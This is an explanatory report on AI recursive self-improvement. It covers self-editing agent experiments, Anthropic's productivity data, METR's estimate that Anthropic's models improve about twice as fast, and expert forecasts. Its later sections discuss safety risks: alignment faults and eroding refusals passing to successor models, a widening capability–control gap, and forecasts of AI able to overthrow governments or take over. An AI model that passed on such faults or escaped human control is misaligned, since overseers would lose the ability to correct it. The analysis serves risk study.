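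| Anthropic's training-code test | Yes | No, each model starts afresh | Not tested | Starting code, goal, correctness checks |
| Anthropic's supervision study | Yes, to a training method | Only partly at larger scale | Not tested | Problem, scoring rubric |
| Conitzer's demonstration | Yes, it trains a new model | Yes, in the new model | No sign of it, as the new model is far weaker | Requests, computing environment |

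In the self-editing experiments, people also supplied the most important component, the language model, and the agents could not change it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code that trains its model, but left this for later because of the computing it would take.

Cost is also the main reason the third question remains so poorly answered. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price, a swap test with three SWE-bench runs for each improver would cost about $130,000, even for changes to the harness alone.

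## What records from inside AI companies show

AI companies already use each new model to help build the next one, and they keep records of how much code their staff produce and how well their models score. These records come from work on leading models, whereas most of the experiments changed only the harness around an existing model. But no company has developed the same models both with and without AI's help, so any estimate of AI's effect depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

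### Anthropic's productivity figures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic published three figures from the first half of 2026. Two count merged code, which is code that staff have added to the company's shared codebase.

| Measure | Result | Main reason it overstates the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Writing code is only part of the work, and AI makes low-value code cheap |
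| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | It counts lines, however useful they are |
| Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |

Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure may even be slightly low as a measure of how much code Claude writes compared with people, because some of the other lines come from automatic tools. But it is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be much less than ten times as productive, and probably less than twice, because AI lets people easily produce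 a lot of code that is worth very little.

Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Given this timing, AI likely caused most of the increase. Anthropic acknowledges that the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Research output could grow much less than the amount of code. If output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), where the other work includes choosing and interpreting experiments, then eight times as much code would only double output with the other work unchanged. Thomas Kwa reached a similar figure in a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*. He argued that under standard economic assumptions, the rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice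 as productive.

The survey covered only the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway, not extra work that people do only because AI makes it easy. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Even with this kind of work excluded, Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4 times.

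METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in its review of a February risk report, which used the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also cited its earlier research, which found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR accepted the report's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Since Anthropic used the survey to argue that AI could not yet do the work, unreliable surveys may understate AI's effect as well as overstate it.

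### Code review as the new bottleneck

As engineers at Anthropic merged more code, human review became a bottleneck. Suppose every four days of writing code used to require one day of review. If AI did all the writing instantly and review took as long as before, the same people could merge at most five times as much code. To merge eight times as much, they would have to review each line faster or have AI do some of the review.

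Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. The company tested this reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching even a third of them is useful. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

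Staff also have more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. The bottleneck can therefore move from writing code to reviewing it, and then to deciding what to work on. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and skilled people in making those decisions.

### Other measures and other companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's AI research and development at about a quarter by the first measure.

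Such a share doesn't show how much faster the work gets. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. But people probably do much of the remaining 74% faster with Claude's help.

Figures from other companies have similar problems. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal AI coding has risen a hundredfold. That share measures how much the company uses AI, and it could grow a great deal without a comparable gain in research. At Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve has found faster kernels, but kernels are only one part of training a model.

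### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR sent staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

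METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for information and decide what METR could publish. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to test those models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

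The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. METR included unreleased models and dated them by when most of Anthropic's staff could use them.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
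| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

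METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 would be a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

The result also depends on where the faster trend begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, quotes two of Anthropic's earlier estimates:

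| Model at which the new trend begins | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio is so high because Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 and came out only two months later. The analysis suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, so the jump might not last.

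Data from later models makes a single jump less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a step up at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace could still explain the public models, but not the unreleased ones. Documents that Anthropic published with earlier models estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more and at about 1.7. With the newest internal models, the estimate rose to 1.9.

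### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but described this judgement as substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

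AI was still mostly helping people. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff described early signs that it might soon do so. Anthropic may therefore have reached partial recursive self-improvement, but people still do much of the research.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the published version. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models.

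Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

METR disclosed other problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

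### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A company whose models improve twice as fast may have researchers who work far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has four steps:

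1. **AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.** This comes from METR's report.
2. **Software has sped up by more than that.** A model's capability depends on its software and its training compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to make up the difference. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.
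3. **Labour has sped up by the square of that.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the square-root formula from the growth models. If experiment compute also stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times.
4. **The uplift has to keep rising.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about 10.

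The second step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software. If that share is *s*, then:

**overall acceleration = *s* × software acceleration + (1 − *s*)**

If software accounts for half of overall progress, it has to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two-thirds.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way and duplicate work.

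The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If software accounts for half of progress, an overall acceleration of 1.4 requires a labour uplift of about 3 in the third step, while an acceleration of 3 requires 25.

It also depends on the relative importance of labour and experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that an uplift of about 5 would double the pace. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which Redwood interprets as a required uplift of about 40. Cotra's formula can produce answers close to all of these, depending on the weights. The table again assumes that software accounts for half of progress, and leaves out the fourth step.

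| Weight on labour | Labour uplift needed to double the pace | Overall acceleration from an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 5 | 3.1 times |
| 1/2 | 9 | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 | 39 | 1.6 times |

The last column uses 12 because that was the average answer in informal polls of Anthropic staff in October 2026. The staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Cotra thinks 12 matches the estimate of 10 surprisingly well, but the match depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight, which the data on past research do not establish.

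Cotra's calculation shows what METR's finding would imply about research inside the company. Cotra assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so the calculation cannot show that it did.

### Benchmarks and real work

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified METR's finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was uncertain how much this progress reflected broader ability.

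Salvaggio emphasises this limitation. Benchmarks mostly contain questions whose answers a computer can check, and companies use reinforcement learning to train models on the same kind of question. The models do get better at these questions, but may not improve as much at choosing a research direction or noticing that an approach has failed. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering, but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and giving up on unproductive approaches.

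*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another test, in which Epoch AI asked models to do its own work, such as graphic design and planning a research project. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch holds their work to the standard it expects from people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

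Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including two newer ones, and none of them reached the standard for an employee on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

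These two models score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index, so the index can miss large differences in how well models do real work. A faster rise in the index is therefore weaker evidence of an equally fast rise in research ability. But the best score on Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82% in a month, so performance on real work is also improving quickly if the two rounds of the test are comparable.

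A model can speed up research even when its work falls short of an employee's standard. A researcher can save days by correcting a draft that is four-fifths finished, if finding the mistakes takes less time than doing the work from scratch. Epoch's results are therefore much better evidence against full RSI than against partial RSI. Most of Epoch's tasks also differ from the engineering that AI does best inside Anthropic.

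Benchmarks are becoming less useful as models approach the maximum scores, as they already have on many of the benchmarks Anthropic uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve. If the questions models still get wrong are unusually hard or contain errors, scores may level off while the models keep improving.

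### The commercial interest

Anthropic had a financial reason to appear to be speeding up, because a company that seems able to improve its products ever faster is likely to attract investors. METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) describes the sale as the largest public stock offering ever, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion. Salvaggio points to the timing and to METR's close ties with the industry, and describes the assessment as "commissioned by Anthropic", although METR took no payment for it.

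This is a good reason to be suspicious of figures that Anthropic collected and chose to publish, such as the amount of code per engineer. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because METR chose its own methods and published both low and high results. But METR relied on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

Anthropic's public risk report in August doesn't fit the charge of hype. It described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling, although the company could have rounded the figure up to impress investors. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

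But Anthropic also had reasons to choose a lower figure. Twice the earlier pace is a threshold in its safety policy, and a higher number might have increased public pressure for regulation. Its commercial interests could therefore have biased its statements in either direction, which is difficult to correct for without seeing the evidence.

### What the records cannot separate

METR's data are good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but the cause is much less clear. A change in training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code then, so the industry's pace nearly doubled without AI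 doing much of the research. People could have found another such improvement in late 2025. AI may have helped them find it, in which case nobody could say exactly how much of the improvement was due to AI.

The effect of computing power is also hard to separate from AI's contribution. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments and for running AI agents. A company can get more work from AI by building a better model or by running more copies of the one it has. Both speed up research, but only the first suggests that improvements in AI are making further improvements easier. A company that spends more on agents every month would show a similar rise in AI use.

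Tuning models to benchmarks could also exaggerate the acceleration. Comparing Anthropic with other companies doesn't settle this, because those companies may tune theirs too, and because Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 could make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration.

A single doubling of the pace also doesn't show that each new model speeds up research more than the last, as partial RSI requires. Staff estimates of their own uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, which would fit compounding gains, but the first figure is a survey median and the second is the average of an informal vote, so they are hard to compare. The capabilities index is not precise enough to help much either. Plausible estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, so METR would be unlikely to notice if a new model raised it from 1.9 to 2.1.

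A company could get better evidence by having some randomly chosen research teams work with last year's model for a few months. If teams with the newest model made more progress with the same staff and compute, the difference would be due to the model. This would be a version of the swap test for a whole laboratory, but the company would have to slow down some of its researchers while competing with other companies.

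## What researchers and forecasters expect

Company records suggest that models have been improving faster, but they cannot show how long that will last, so people often ask researchers and forecasters. Some have seen evidence that companies keep private, and all can consider factors that a growth model leaves out. But the answers depend on who takes part and how the interviewers word their questions.

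### Interviews with AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people.

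Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have named the risk while also having these doubts.

Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected it to need conceptual breakthroughs.

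The interviews took place before the rapid progress of 2026. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, a milestone that may already have passed. A year later, informal polls of Anthropic staff gave an average of 12 times, although people were still doing much of the research. Field and colleagues also cite two earlier interview studies, but these had only eight and five participants and focused on bottlenecks and forecasts of AI's abilities.

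### Surveys of forecasters

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent forecasting records on other subjects but were not AI specialists (METR, 2025). The main question was about "effective compute", which combines hardware and algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

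Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean progress at least three times as fast. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
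|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR points out that this condition removes most of the disagreement between the groups, but that is because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts' median hardly changed, so even the experts thought that AI this good at research would probably not triple the pace of progress in time. They put the chance of a tripling above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

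The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close this gap. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

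METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but this does not settle the question because it concerns one company, a different measure and a smaller acceleration. The last two-year period that could count is 2027 and 2028.

The newest large survey forecasts a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 by its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that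 happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not even odds. The question also asks when other panel members will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after a critic found an error related to a question framed this way. AI could also automate AI research well before it could do every office job.

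### The dated forecasts of 2026

Several people gave shorter and more specific forecasts in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports one by Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, debated the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel also interviewed Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had also changed its estimate.

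| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI makes a better version of itself on request, with no human help | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
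| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same as for Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Only the forecasts from the debate can be compared directly. Clark's event requires AI to do little more than barely manage without people, which Cotra calls adequacy, and the improvement could be small. The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher is closer to parity, since losing the AIs would hurt the company more than losing the people. Christiano's event requires far more than either, because the AI must be able to defeat a government, which even an excellent AI researcher might not be able to do.

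AI that could replace a company's researchers could probably also build its own successor without them. The AI Futures Project's forecast therefore implies that Clark's event will probably be possible in 2027, a year before Clark's deadline.

Kokotajlo and Erdil were asked about an explosion, which also requires rapid growth in ability. Erdil's two answers are consistent, since a person can give a one-in-five chance of an explosion within two years and still think full automation will probably take more than a decade. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

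The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause could make their dates wrong without showing that they had misjudged the technology. News reports often leave out such conditions. The headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), in Defense One, gives the early end of the range, with superintelligent AI arriving perhaps "as soon as next year".

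Company targets show what a company is trying to do, but not how likely it thinks success is. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The company announced in September that it had built a research "intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

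### What changed people's minds in autumn 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share in it to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They had not expected so large an effect. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

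They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
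| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. Davidson's model also assumes a software intelligence explosion will happen, which is part of the dispute. The last method relies on a small, unusual set of runs because the model gave the 1.7 figure such a low probability.

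When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration was only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, it would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast, and much of the reason for the new forecast would disappear. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

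*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will automate most AI research and development within a few years. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. It tentatively extrapolates that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

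The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind in November. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030. This progress is good evidence that AI can produce new ideas in a difficult field, though proofs are much easier to check than most AI research.

### What the dissenters doubt

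Erdil's median date for full automation is far off, but he still expects substantial progress in the near term. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people had for years used one generation of models to help build the next. He said attempts to have models train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. A doctoral student interviewed by Field and colleagues said it is hard to train a model to produce ideas that change a whole field, because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance.

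Another doubt came from a reader who uses AI at work every day and told Patel that the claims did not match their experience. Patel partly agrees, and has long argued that current models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. This objection is stronger against forecasts of AI that can do every job than against forecasts of automated AI research, because AI companies can build their own work around what the models do well.

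A shortage of data may also slow AI's progress in other fields more than in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In AI research, agents can partly make up for the shortage by testing changes and learning from the results, but in fields such as biology they may need slow and expensive experiments. An AI that surpassed every AI researcher in 2027 might therefore take years to surpass every biologist, whereas the AI Futures Project expects that the two events could come close together.

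The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that debates about AI safety should focus on the timing of an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) also points to a September guest post by Ramez Naam on the same blog, which argued that an explosion was not imminent.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about signs that AI was speeding up AI research. The median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although a reader noted that this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

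The same thing happened in the spring 2026 survey. Experts predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a person. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Similarly, a METR forecaster wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that predictions they had made about software engineering in mid-January already seemed much too conservative a month later. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended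 to take six to 18 months.

The AI Futures Project has predicted some developments too early and others too late. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the year its members considered most likely, although their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to 75%, yet by November they estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI speeds up research at a lower level of ability than they had thought, or METR's estimate is too high.

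The questions scored so far are mostly about benchmarks and particular tasks, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of an intelligence explosion, so this record doesn't show that the shortest forecasts are the best. When Epoch AI examined predictions about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups can predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree about whether the progress they measure will lead to a rapid acceleration.

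### Who makes the forecasts

The respondents are not a random sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal connections, including a training programme for AI safety researchers. They also sought out people who disagreed, but people who don't take the subject seriously may be less likely to agree to an hour-long interview about it.

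The forecasts also share sources and people. METR's measurements of task length influenced the interview participants, the expert panel and the AI Futures Project's earlier models. Clark and Davidson both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and the AI Futures Project uses Davidson's model as one of its methods. If METR's measurements or Anthropic's data were misleading, many of these forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

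Company staff know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but also have reasons to make progress sound fast. Axios calls Anthropic's warnings partly "a positioning play", because the company has built its brand on responsibility. Participants in Field and colleagues' study noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics may feel pressure to sound sceptical instead. One said a researcher who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

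The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, yet its dates are earlier than Clark's, so commercial interest does not explain the shortest forecasts. People who campaign for a slowdown have their own reason to stress urgency, but Lifland and colleagues published the calculations behind their dates, so critics can check which assumptions matter. Clark's 60% is harder to examine because in the interview he cites a broad trend as its basis and gives no calculation.

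## How self-improvement changes the analysis of risk

The forecasts are mostly about how soon AI will become much more capable. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would be dangerous no matter how its developers had made it. Self-improvement adds other risks, because it affects how much warning people get, whether faults pass from one model to the next, and who controls the result. Most of these risks can arise while people still lead the research.

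### How far the process might go

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic describes three possible futures:

- **Progress stalls, but existing AI spreads.** Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, and expects major changes even so. In the first weeks of one security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could fix them.
- **AI does most of the development work, while people set directions and judge results.** A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Governments could also watch whole populations, and propagandists could tailor manipulation to each person.
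- **AI builds its own successors.** This is full RSI. The supply of computing power, or the discovery of ways to use it better, sets the pace, and people mostly check the work.

Anthropic thinks the second future is the most likely. It is least certain about alignment in the third, meaning whether a model's goals would match what people intend. Models might solve alignment problems that people could not, or stop development if they failed to solve them. But faults that are rare in today's models might become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors.

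Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome if full RSI takes off. At the first, AI is much better at things like hacking and proving theorems, but still acts mainly through computers. At the second, it acts in the physical world by itself, for example by running robot factories, but people can still follow its reasoning. At the third, it thinks in concepts that people lack, so they could not give it useful feedback even if it asked. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

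Stronger computer security would help at the first level but might make little difference at the third. At a safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions for starting RSI. Suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure AI would not use space probes to take over most of the universe. He thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes, and he is not sure how anyone could show which level to expect.

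### Less time to respond

Suppose a government needs two years to write a safety rule and bring it into force. If AI improves at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the rule arrives after four years' worth of progress at the old pace.

Partial recursive self-improvement is enough to make institutions fall behind AI progress, and faster progress from any other cause would have the same effect. Institutions can learn to match the new pace after a single jump in speed, but if self-improvement compounds, the pace keeps rising and they fall behind again.

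*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the "capability–control gap" as the difference between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap can widen without becoming dangerous if the safeguards had enough margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Capability and control have no common scale, so the idea helps to organise questions but does not measure risk.

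### Flaws that pass to successors

When a model writes training data for the next model or grades its answers, its faults can carry over. Suppose a model refuses 100 dangerous requests, and each generation passes on 90% of the refusals it inherited. The next model refuses 90 of them, the one after that refuses 81, and the fifth refuses only 59. The number doesn't have to fall if each generation corrects the faults it inherits.

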